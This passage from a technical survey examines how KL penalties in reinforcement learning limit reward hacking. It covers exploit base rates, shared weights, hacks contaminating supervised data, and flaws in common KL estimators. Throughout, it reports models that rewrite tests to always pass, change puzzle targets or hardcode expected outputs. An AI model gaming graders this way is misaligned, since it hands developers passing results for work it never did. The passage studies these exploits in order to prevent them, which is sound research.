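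Kruszewski and colleagues treat the filtered model as the ideal result of training, since it always passes and keeps the reference policy's variety of solutions. They argue that ordinary RL tends to lose this variety, so they trained a model to match the filtered model directly, using a family of divergences that lie between the forward and reverse KL. Dymetman explains that the reverse KL itself cannot be used for this because the divergence from the policy to the filtered model is always infinite. The filtered model gives failing responses a probability of exactly zero, while every ordinary language model gives them at least a little.

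Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. Versions close to the forward KL had the best coverage of the methods compared, measured by the chance that at least one of 256 attempts at a theorem succeeds. Versions close to the reverse KL did better on single attempts. Variety is valuable here because a hard theorem may have only proofs that the model rarely produces. But if the grader were flawed, the target would also include exploits, in the same ratio to correct solutions as under the reference policy. The same applies to the simpler method of fine-tuning on samples from the reference policy that pass the grader. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this is a forward-KL method with the same target.

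### Small differences in reward

The ratio between two responses' probabilities stays the same as under the reference policy only if their rewards are exactly equal. Otherwise it changes by a factor of exp(difference/β), which is enormous at the values of β that developers often use. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the example of a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001. The ratio then shifts toward the higher-reward response by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

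The easy task was safe only because correct solutions outnumbered exploits 500 to 1, and a small bonus for short programs can outweigh that ratio when β is low. Exploits that print stored outputs are often short, so suppose they earn 0.05 more than correct solutions. The exploit's share of accepted responses then rises from 0.2% to only 0.33% at β = 0.1, but to 23% at β = 0.01 and nearly 100% at β = 0.001.

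The paper also gives the penalty strength at which the preference switches. Two responses are equally likely at the optimum when

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log reference probability)

In a simulation, one response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the second response becomes more common than the first once β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. For the exploit with the 0.05 bonus, the switch comes at β = 0.05/ln(500), or 0.008. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.0062 is enough to make the exploit more common than correct solutions. When running RL at a low β, it therefore helps to check whether any small terms in the reward, such as those for length, formatting or speed, favor an exploit.

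Because of the same sensitivity, a small deduction in reward can make an exploit much rarer. If a check recognized every exploit on the hard task and deducted 0.05 from its reward, the exploit's share of accepted responses would fall from 99% to 40% at β = 0.01, and to almost nothing at β = 0.001.

To preserve variety, the paper recommends giving extra reward to accepted responses that the reference policy seldom produces, just enough to make all accepted responses equally likely at the optimum. This helps if everything the grader accepts is good. With a flawed grader, it removes the advantage that correct solutions had from being common. For example, if a prompt had one correct response and one exploit, the exploit would rise to half of the accepted responses, however rare it was under the reference policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes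 inverse probability scaling for a similar purpose. Methods of this kind need particular care when the grader may accept bad responses.

### Why limited models collapse onto a few answers

Models trained with a KL penalty often produce less varied outputs than the optimal policy would. In an experiment from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the language model Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward of 1 for answering with either 1 or 2 in the right format. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the reference policy preferred. The optimal policy would have kept both numbers in the reference policy's proportions, so the runs that settled on 2 had clearly departed from it.

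Dymetman traces this kind of collapse to the way the objective ranks policies that fall short of the optimum. The difference in the objective between two policies is

(difference in success rate) − β × (difference in KL from the reference)

At small β, even a slight advantage in success rate outweighs a large increase in KL. He gives an example with five possible answers, three of them valid. One policy is valid 93% of the time and divides probability among the valid answers in the same proportions as the filtered model. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With his numbers, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both, but a real network may be unable to represent it.

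Concentrated policies are also easy for a language model to learn. The model can produce one particular response by making the right token likely at each step, whereas matching the filtered model requires adjusting its probabilities at every point where responses branch, in proportion to how likely each branch is to lead to a response that passes. In Dymetman's three-token experiment, the policy could not look back at the first token. When trained with a weak penalty, it ended at a total variation distance of about 0.67 from the filtered model, although the same restricted model could have come within 0.37. The penalized objective scored the more distant policy higher because it passed more often.

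Collapse can also happen when the model can represent the filtered model. In a variant of the experiment without the restriction, training at small β still drew the policy toward a few answers before it could reach the optimum. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced this collapse, so the order in which a developer applies penalty strengths can affect the result.

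When training collapses in this way, the reference ratio no longer determines what share of the accepted responses are exploits. A rare exploit may disappear, or it may be among the few answers the model still produces. Dymetman's argument gives some reason to worry about exploits that work the same way on every problem. A few lines of code that make any test suite report success are easier to learn than a different correct program for each problem, and they may pass more reliably.

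### When prompts share the same weights

Li and colleagues tested how the range of prompts on which an exploit works affects its rise during training. They trained a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, covering every ordered pair of numbers from 2 to 9. The possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The model is small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer to every prompt throughout training, rather than estimating these probabilities from samples.

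The grader accepts the correct product and, in the main experiment, one wrong string per prompt, called a leak. The experiment varied how many prompts share the same leak, from a different one for each of the 64 prompts to a single one for all 64. In both cases the grader accepts one of the 99 wrong answers to each prompt, so an audit that counted its errors would find no difference.

After supervised training, the starting model had an average accuracy of 44.1%. It solved some problems most of the time and others almost never, and leaks made up 3% of its training target. Its *hack fraction*, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts, was 12.8%. By the filter result, it should stay there at the penalized optimum, regardless of β or how many prompts share a leak.

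Without a KL penalty, the hack fraction fell to 2.5% and accuracy rose to 97.4% when each prompt had its own leak. When all prompts shared one leak, the hack fraction averaged 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. The 16.0% is not a clear increase over 12.8%, since the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% with a median of 11%. But larger learning rates and other training algorithms strongly amplified the shared leak.

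| Training setup and learning rate | Change in hack fraction when each prompt has its own leak (points) | Change when all prompts share one leak (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO with groups of 8, 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| Plain gradient descent, 0.3 | −7.7 | +86.7 |
| Adam, separate parameters for each prompt, 0.03 | +16.1 | +16.4 |

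Adam is a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The shared leak did worse than the separate leaks at every learning rate where training converged, but whether a given leak rose or fell in absolute terms depended on the learning rate. In the last row, where the prompts share no parameters, the number of prompts that accept a leak makes almost no difference.

The explanation is that an update on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others. When the model gives a wrong string on a prompt that accepts it, the update makes the string more likely on all prompts. When it gives the same string on a prompt that rejects it, the string has a negative advantage and the update makes it less likely on all of them. In the simplest case, the string is equally likely on every prompt and each prompt affects the others equally. If a fraction u of the prompts accept the string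 and the model currently passes at a rate V, then the net push is proportional to

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

At a pass rate of 50%, a string that every prompt accepts gets a push of +0.5, and one that only one prompt in 64 accepts gets −0.48. Since V rises during training, the push on a string that only some prompts accept can start out positive and later turn negative. The formula does not include the number of wrong answers that the grader accepts on each prompt. Li and colleagues varied the number of prompts sharing a leak and the grader's error rate, both over an eightfold range. The number of prompts explained 43% of the variation in the log-odds of leaks, and the error rate explained 12%.

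To confirm that sharing weights was the cause, they gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, with the same starting weights. The number of prompts that accepted a leak then no longer had an effect. With one leak on all prompts, the copies' hack fraction fell by 9.0 points and their accuracy reached 95.9%.

The fraction u is only a rough guide, because the effect of training also depends on which prompts the model already tends to answer wrongly. In the main experiment, supervised training had made each leak more likely on the prompts that accept it, so the prompts that reject it counteracted it only weakly. Li and colleagues also trained starting models that produced the shared wrong string about equally often on every prompt, then changed only which prompts accepted it. At the learning rate chosen by their selection rule, training then suppressed the string even when half the prompts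 accepted it. The formula also covers only one way prompts affect each other, and the remaining effects were about as large. Even with a small correction term, u − V predicted the direction of the change on only 53% of individual prompts, about chance. A fuller version that used the measured probability of the string on each prompt and the measured effects between prompts was right on 70%.

Policy gradients can change the ratio between two equally rewarded answers even without shared weights. When a policy has separate parameters for each prompt, plain gradient training shifts the ratio toward the more common answer. This would lower the exploit's share of accepted responses below 0.2% on the easy programming task and raise it above 99% on the hard one. Training with Adam does not reliably follow this pattern, and a leak that starts out less likely than the correct answer can overtake it.

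These results can help a developer decide which grader errors to fix first. Li and colleagues trained a starting model with both kinds of leak, one shared by all prompts and one specific to each, and compared two repairs to the grader. Each repair removed 64 wrong answers from the accepted set. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared leak removed and 90.9% with the separate leaks removed. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points. The grader's scores were at least 0.973 in every condition, so a developer could not have told from the training reward which repair was better.

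### A penalty that removed a benefit

Li and colleagues also trained with a KL penalty at several strengths, computing the divergence exactly. The penalty kept the hack fraction closer to its starting value, as expected from the filter result. That would help against a leak that training amplifies, but it did harm when each prompt had its own leak, because training without a penalty reduced the hack fraction in that case. Raising β to 0.3 eliminated the 10.4-point drop in the hack fraction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

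The accuracy fell because the penalty preserved leaks that training would otherwise have removed and, on some problems, stopped the model from learning to pass more often. Applying the formula for the optimum at β = 0.3 to the distribution that supervised training aimed for gives about 82% correct answers, 11% leaks and 7% answers that the grader rejects, so the leaks account for a little more than half of the loss. A KL penalty improves the mix of accepted responses only if the reference policy's mix is better than the one that training would reach without the penalty.

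How far these numbers carry over to large language models is uncertain. The answers are two tokens long, so a shared exploit is always the same string, whereas a coding agent might use the same trick through many different programs. Li and colleagues also planted the leaks during supervised training, at around 3% or more of the answers on each prompt that accepts them. If the base rate were 1 in 10,000, most training batches might contain no example of the exploit to reinforce or suppress. They suggest that differences in how widely an exploit works could explain why some experiments on larger models find amplified hacking and others find only what the reference model already did, but they have not tested this on those models.

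## Estimating the base rate and the chance that training finds the behavior

A behavior's ceiling and its share of accepted responses both depend on its base rate p. The direct way to estimate p is to sample responses from the reference policy and count how many show the behavior. For rare behaviors the count is often zero, which limits how large p is likely to be but doesn't show that p is zero.

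### What a clean sample rules out

If a behavior has probability p, then n independent samples all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. So if a behavior does not occur in n samples, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

Seeing no instance of an exploit in 10,000 samples puts its base rate below 3 in 10,000. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the KL penalty caps an exploit at that limit at 87% of responses on prompts where nothing else passes. The cap is above one half for any base rate above 1 in 22,000, and an exploit with a base rate of 1 in 22,000 would be missing from 10,000 samples about 64% of the time.

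Ruling out a ceiling above one half takes roughly 3 × exp(Δ/β) samples, none of which show the behavior. Halving β squares the exponential, so testing quickly becomes impractical as β shrinks.

| β (reward gap of 1) | Base rate at which the ceiling is one half | Clean samples needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4% | 86 |
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 450 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 66,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000002% | 1.5 billion |

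A developer can also use the upper limit on p to choose β. If 10,000 samples contain no exploit, keeping the exploit rate to 1% requires a β of 0.28, compared with 0.22 if the base rate were known to be 1 in 10,000.

The limit of 3/n assumes that the tester recognizes every occurrence. If the check catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. A checker that wrongly flags 1 response in 10,000 gives an estimated rate of 10⁻⁴ for a behavior that never occurs, so someone should read the flagged responses. The tester also has to sample from the model's full distribution. Many deployments use a temperature below 1 or discard improbable tokens, and either setting can hide a behavior that would appear when sampling at temperature 1 during training.

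### Rates on individual prompts

The rule of three bounds only the average rate over the tester's mix of prompts. If a tester samples one response to each of 10,000 prompts and none shows the behavior, the rate on any one prompt could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence.

Suppose an exploit works on 1% of prompts and appears in 1% of the responses to them, so its average rate is 1 in 10,000. At β = 0.2, the odds rule gives a ceiling of 1.5% when applied to this average, but 60% on the prompts where the exploit works. It therefore helps to sample many responses to some prompts, especially those the model rarely solves.

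Rates vary this much in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took five models trained to refuse harmful requests and sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

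They then had another model write 25 paraphrases of nearly every request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst paraphrase. If a behavior with these rates were the only way to earn a reward of 1, its ceiling at β = 0.1 would be 0.3% with the original wording and 99.99% with the paraphrase.

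A training set may contain far more prompts than anyone can test in depth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small tested set to forecast the highest rate of a behavior among many prompts. The researchers measured the behavior's probability p on each tested prompt and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Using the ten highest scores, they fitted a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line to a fraction of 1 in 90,000, for example, gives a forecast for the worst of 90,000 prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions.

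In their main test, Jones and colleagues used prompts that tried to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous substances. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest success rate of any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some were much further off. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the tested prompts.

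Those tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate exactly. A smaller test sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword. In that test, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest rate would exceed one half.

The method assumes that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the rest, which a developer can ensure by testing a random subset of the training prompts. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. The fit also needs about ten prompts with a measurable rate, so it doesn't work for a behavior that no tested prompt has produced.

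### Estimating rates too low to sample

Importance sampling can measure lower rates than counting can. The tester samples from an altered model, called the proposal, that shows the behavior often, and weights each occurrence by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal produces a certain exploit 1,000 times as often as the original does, each instance counts, on average, as one thousandth of an occurrence.

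Angell and colleagues created their proposal distributions by adding a vector that makes harmful answers more likely to the model's internal activations. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around 10⁻⁴. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answers, so it does not verify much lower estimates such as 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

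Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of rarer behaviors. They trained a copy of the model to show the behavior, with a penalty that kept the copy close to the original, and used the copy as the proposal. The training needs no examples of the behavior, only a differentiable signal that tends to rise as the behavior becomes more likely. They tested the method in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, on more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2, 95% of estimates fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value, on average across events.

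An error of that size matters little for choosing β, which depends on the logarithm of the base rate. Undetected variants are a greater danger. If an exploit can take several forms and the proposal produces only one, the estimate omits the others and is too low. Yang and colleagues point out that you can't detect this error from the samples, because they don't contain the missing forms.

Another approach estimates the probability of a behavior without requiring any examples of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this approach with importance sampling in transformers of one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice, using about 65,000 model calls. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and established the true probabilities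 from 4.3 billion samples per input distribution.

Quadratic logit decomposition estimates the probability that a model produces a given token, without needing an example of an input that triggers it. The method records the activations just before the model's output layer and splits each into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

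In the four-layer model, the better of two importance sampling methods had a typical error (root mean square on a logarithmic scale) of about a factor of 5. The typical error was a factor of 9 for quadratic logit decomposition and 14 for always guessing one well-chosen constant. These figures understate every method's error, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled the estimates using the known true probabilities.

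Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this rescaling, since a developer who doesn't know the true probability could not apply it. The importance sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method, which moves through activation space toward the rare output in stages, had less bias but more scatter from token to token. An overestimate is the safer error when setting a penalty because it leads to a higher β.

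Wu and Hilton varied the input and always took the model's top token, whereas a base rate concerns many sampled tokens in response to a fixed prompt. Their errors show how hard the problem is even in tiny models, but do not transfer directly to a coding agent. All of these methods require someone to define the behavior first, so they cannot estimate the rate of an exploit that nobody has thought of.

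### The chance that training samples the behavior

The ceiling describes a fully optimized policy, but RL can directly reward only the responses it samples during training (rollouts). If a behavior stays at its base rate p, the probability that N rollouts include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Base rate | 100,000 rollouts | 5.3 million rollouts (as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
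| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 99.5% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% | 5.2% |

At β = 0.02, the ceiling is close to 100% for all three base rates. A run of 100,000 rollouts would still miss a behavior with a base rate of 10⁻⁶ about nine times in ten. The protection then comes from the run's limited length rather than the penalty, so it shrinks as developers train for longer.

Whether training finds a behavior depends on its average base rate over the training rollouts, but the ceiling depends on its rate on each prompt. An exploit that appears in 1% of responses to one prompt in 10,000 has an average rate of 10⁻⁶. Training would probably miss it in 100,000 rollouts, but if it does appear, it will be on a prompt where its ceiling is high.

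To be 95% confident before training that a run has at most a 5% chance of sampling the behavior, a developer needs about 58 times as many test samples as the run has rollouts, and none of them can show the behavior. Checking the rollouts during training takes far less work.

A KL penalty does little to prevent training from finding a rare behavior, because a policy is not penalized for keeping the behavior at its base rate. The penalty can, however, limit increases in the behavior's probability before the first instance appears. For example, rewarding programs that treat special cases separately might make a program that recognizes test inputs more likely before one has appeared. Even when a first instance does appear, GRPO does not reinforce it if the rest of its group also passes.

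### Hacking examples in supervised training data

Supervised training before RL can greatly raise the base rate of an exploit. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always succeed.

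OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 worked solutions, of which the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini mostly resorted to when it had failed to solve a puzzle. Filtering by the test could not remove them because hacks also pass the test.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open-weight models with RL alone, and only two learned to hack. After supervised training on filtered data that still contained some hacks, several others began RL with hacking rates near zero but started exploiting the test within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was hacking on 96% of puzzles by the end. When the researchers removed the hacks from the supervised data and repeated the same RL, Qwen's hacking rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition.

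The same contamination affected the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. A further experiment used supervised datasets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Higher shares generally led to earlier hacking, and Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at all three shares. The 5% dataset contained 100 hacks, fewer than the roughly 190 in the original data, so for this model the share of hacks seems to have mattered more than their number.

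The supervised data also influenced which exploit the model learned. After contaminated training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through RL alone, changed the target instead.

The published GRPO settings list no KL coefficient, so the experiment does not show whether a penalty would have slowed the rise. A penalty measured from the contaminated model would take its raised hacking rate as the baseline, so it would not undo the contamination. Cleaning the supervised data would lower the ceiling on the hacking rate.

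### Predicting when hacking will take over

Even an accurate base rate does not determine how quickly an exploit spreads. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 RL runs on LeetCode programming problems with two small Qwen3 models, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. A model that hacked more often before RL could take substantially longer to reach onset than one that hacked less often. For the same starting model, the time to onset also varied widely with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem. More rollouts per problem could make onset earlier, consistent with the discovery formula.

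One simulator predicts when hacking will begin in a new training setup, without running the training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, estimated from 1,024 responses in the main environment. At each step, it draws simulated rollouts and uses them to update the probabilities, both for the sampled problems and for others. It estimates the size of these updates from a few real training runs.

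For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset in eight setups of the 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating the onset from five real runs of each setup did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

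The simulator's error varied by setup. It was 19% with 32 rollouts per problem and exactly zero with a low learning rate. Predictions from five real runs also had zero error on the low-learning-rate setup, probably because hacking never reached one half, so every run was assigned the final step as its onset. Without that setup, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The simulator was only slightly better than five real runs at predicting onsets in the fastest fifth of runs, which matter most for deciding when to stop.

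They also used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, tended to make hacking happen earlier.

The simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector for the hack, so it cannot be used to predict an unknown exploit. It also has the least data on the rarest hacks. If 1,024 responses to a problem contain none, the simulator starts from a small assumed value, though the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. In a second environment, where the tests were visible in the prompt, programs that hardcoded the expected outputs came to dominate, even though they were much rarer at first than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass.

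These runs used a KL penalty, with β at 0.001 by default and 0.01 in some cases. Both values are far too low to limit an exploit at the optimum. None of the eight predicted setups varied β, and the simulator has no separate term for the penalty, so the simulator's accuracy under a penalty strong enough to limit an exploit is unknown.

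## Implementing the penalty: estimator, placement and reference policy

A KL penalty can place no limit on a rare behavior even when β is sensible and the logged KL divergence is accurate. The ceilings calculated so far assume that each update follows the gradient of the penalized objective, that the divergence covers complete responses, and that the reference stays fixed. Widely used code breaks one or more of these assumptions.

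### Three estimates of the divergence

There are far too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training code estimates it from the responses that it samples. For each one, let w be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The three common estimates are

k1 = −ln w

k2 = ½ (ln w)²

k3 = w − 1 − ln w

In the running example, once training has raised the exploit's probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half, an exploit has w = 0.0002 and any other response has w = 2.

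| Estimate | Exploit | Any other response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 8.52 | −0.69 | 3.91 |
| k2 | 36.3 | 0.24 | 18.3 |
| k3 | 7.52 | 0.31 | 3.91 |

The true divergence is 3.91 nats, which k1 and k3 match on average, while k2's average is far too high. k2 is accurate only when the policy is near the reference. For example, if a behavior rises from 50% to 55%, k2's average and the true divergence are both 0.0050 nats.

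k3 is never negative, and it usually varies less between samples than k1 does. In this example its standard deviation is 3.6, compared with 4.6 for k1. This is why many developers prefer it, although Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, show that its variance can become infinite when the policy has nearly abandoned responses that the reference still produces.

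### Why a correct value can have the wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the divergence, not its value. Changing the weights affects the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how likely the policy is to sample it. If an implementation adds an estimate of the divergence to the loss and differentiates it, the gradient captures only the change in the log-ratios. If it instead treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts it from the reward, the gradient captures only the change in sampling.

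For k1, the change in the log-ratios averages to zero, so placing k1 in the reward gives the complete gradient. If k1 is placed in the loss instead, the reference's probability is a constant that disappears on differentiation, leaving only zero-mean noise.

Liu and colleagues compare these choices by the coefficient each one uses to push down the log-probability of a sampled response. The table applies their formulas to the exploit when its share is one half.

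| Implementation | Coefficient | Exploit | Any other response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward, or k2 as loss | −ln w | 8.52 | −0.69 | 9.21 |
| k3 as loss | 1 − w | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| k3 in reward | w − 1 − ln w | 7.52 | 0.31 | 7.21 |
| k1 as loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the difference in penalty between the exploit and other responses matters, because pushing every response down equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exploit's probability stops rising when β times this difference equals the reward gap. For k1 in the reward and a gap of 1, this happens at β = 1/9.21, or 0.109, as the odds rule gives. k2 used as a loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, even though k2's value is wrong.

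Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give another example of how an estimate's value can fail to determine its gradient. Multiplying the w − 1 term in k3 by any constant leaves the estimate's average unchanged, because w averages to 1, but it multiplies the gradient by that constant when the estimate is used as a loss. Estimates with the same average can therefore impose penalties of any strength, including zero.

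k3 in the reward has a different fault. Its coefficient is positive whether a response has become more or less likely than under the reference, so it can push a response that is already too rare down further. In the running example, once the exploit's share passes about 91%, this penalty favors the exploit.

Experiments support the algebra. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 math prompts at β = 0.5. When they used k1 as a loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition math at four values of β from 0.05 to 1. Using k1 as a loss made training unstable at some values for Qwen and at three of the four for Llama. Using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value.

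k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss both trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on math tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain, in relative terms. For Llama the advantages were 16% and 4%. These scores measure accuracy, so they do not show how well either version limits an exploit.

To apply k1 in the reward in veRL, a common training library, Shah and colleagues recommend turning on its KL-in-reward option and selecting the estimator named "kl". In OpenRLHF, the developer selects k1 and leaves the KL loss off.

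### The ceiling under GRPO's usual loss

GRPO normally uses k3 as a loss. Tang and Munos show that, for a single choice, this gives the gradient of the forward KL, so training approaches a different optimum from the one behind the odds rule. For a very rare exploit with share q, the forward KL is close to −ln(1 − q), and the objective becomes

qΔ + β ln(1 − q)

If β is below Δ, the maximum is at q = 1 − β/Δ. This formula doesn't include the base rate, so a base rate a hundred times lower barely changes how common the exploit can become.

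| β (reward gap of 1) | Base rate | Ceiling with k1 in reward | Ceiling with k3 as loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.016% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.027% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.074% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 69% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.2% | 90% |

The difference comes from the coefficients. Once an exploit is common, −ln w is larger the rarer the exploit was under the reference, with no upper limit, whereas 1 − w never exceeds 1. For behaviors that were already fairly common under the reference, k3 can be stricter. At β = 0.1 and a base rate of 1%, it gives a ceiling of 90%, compared with 99.6% for k1 in the reward.

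In ordinary training, a developer may not notice the difference between using k3 as a loss and using the correct gradient. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math at β = 0.001, and the two methods achieved about the same reward at each level of divergence. They suggest that the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference. When they trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model that it started far from, k3 as a loss did little to reduce the reverse KL. A policy that has gone from using an exploit 1 time in 10,000 to using it half the time is also far from the reference, even if the rest of its behavior has hardly changed.

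### Whole responses and single tokens

The ceilings use the divergence of the complete response, which is the expected sum of the per-token divergences. Many programs report the per-token average instead. A policy that always uses the exploit has a divergence of 9.21 nats, which averages only 0.0092 nats per token over a 1,000-token response.

If code subtracts the average per-token KL from a reward for the whole response, it effectively divides β by the response length. At 1,000 tokens, a nominal β of 0.1 becomes 0.0001. Averaging the KL in the loss does not have this effect if the code divides the reward term by the same number of tokens.

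A loss that sums the penalty over tokens can still omit part of the gradient. Tang and Munos point out that choosing a token also affects the divergence at later tokens, because it influences which text comes next. A token-level loss penalizes each token only for its own divergence, not for leading to text that the reference policy would rarely produce.

Suppose an exploit needs two unlikely tokens, each with a 1% probability under the reference given the tokens before it. At β = 0.1, the correct penalty on the whole response limits the exploit's probability to 69%. If each token receives only its own reverse KL penalty, the first token's penalty doesn't reflect the unlikely choice at the second, and the exploit's probability reaches 99%. With k3 as a loss on each token, it reaches 80%.

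k2 as a loss is therefore equivalent to k1 in the reward only if the code squares the log-ratio of the whole response. Summing the squared log-ratios of individual tokens gives the partial gradient. With k1 in the reward, each token's update has to include the penalties on later tokens. Exempting some tokens from the penalty, as some developers do to help exploration, loosens the limit further.

*DeepSeek-R1* notes that PPO's KL penalty, which accumulates over the response, may implicitly penalize length and so keep the model from learning to reason for longer. That gave DeepSeek a reason to avoid a cumulative penalty, but a limit on the probability of a whole strategy depends on that accumulation. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, the complete gradient also reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss.

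### Normalized rewards and reused samples

GRPO's normalization of rewards weakens a separate KL loss, as calculated earlier. Subtracting the penalty from the raw reward before any normalization, as Liu and colleagues recommend, can prevent this, because both are then divided by the same number and β still sets the penalty's size relative to the reward. The ceilings for unnormalized rewards then apply. But this works poorly when each group has its own standard deviation. If every program in a group fails, only the penalty distinguishes them, and normalization scales its small differences up to a standard deviation of one, whatever the value of β. Using one standard deviation for the whole batch largely avoids this problem, as does Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

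All the gradient results also assume that the current policy produced the samples. Often an earlier version did, because the code takes several gradient steps per batch or generates responses while training continues. Weighting each response by PPO's probability ratio corrects for this. PPO's update applies this weight automatically to a penalty in the reward, according to Liu and colleagues, while implementations that use a KL loss commonly omit it.

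Shah and colleagues tested training in which the sampling policy lagged by 5, 10 or 20 updates, with β = 0.005. None of the four combinations of estimator (k1 or k3) and placement (in the reward or as a loss) gives an exact gradient in this setting. Using k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss still stabilized training that was otherwise unstable, but the other two combinations did not.

### Choosing the reference

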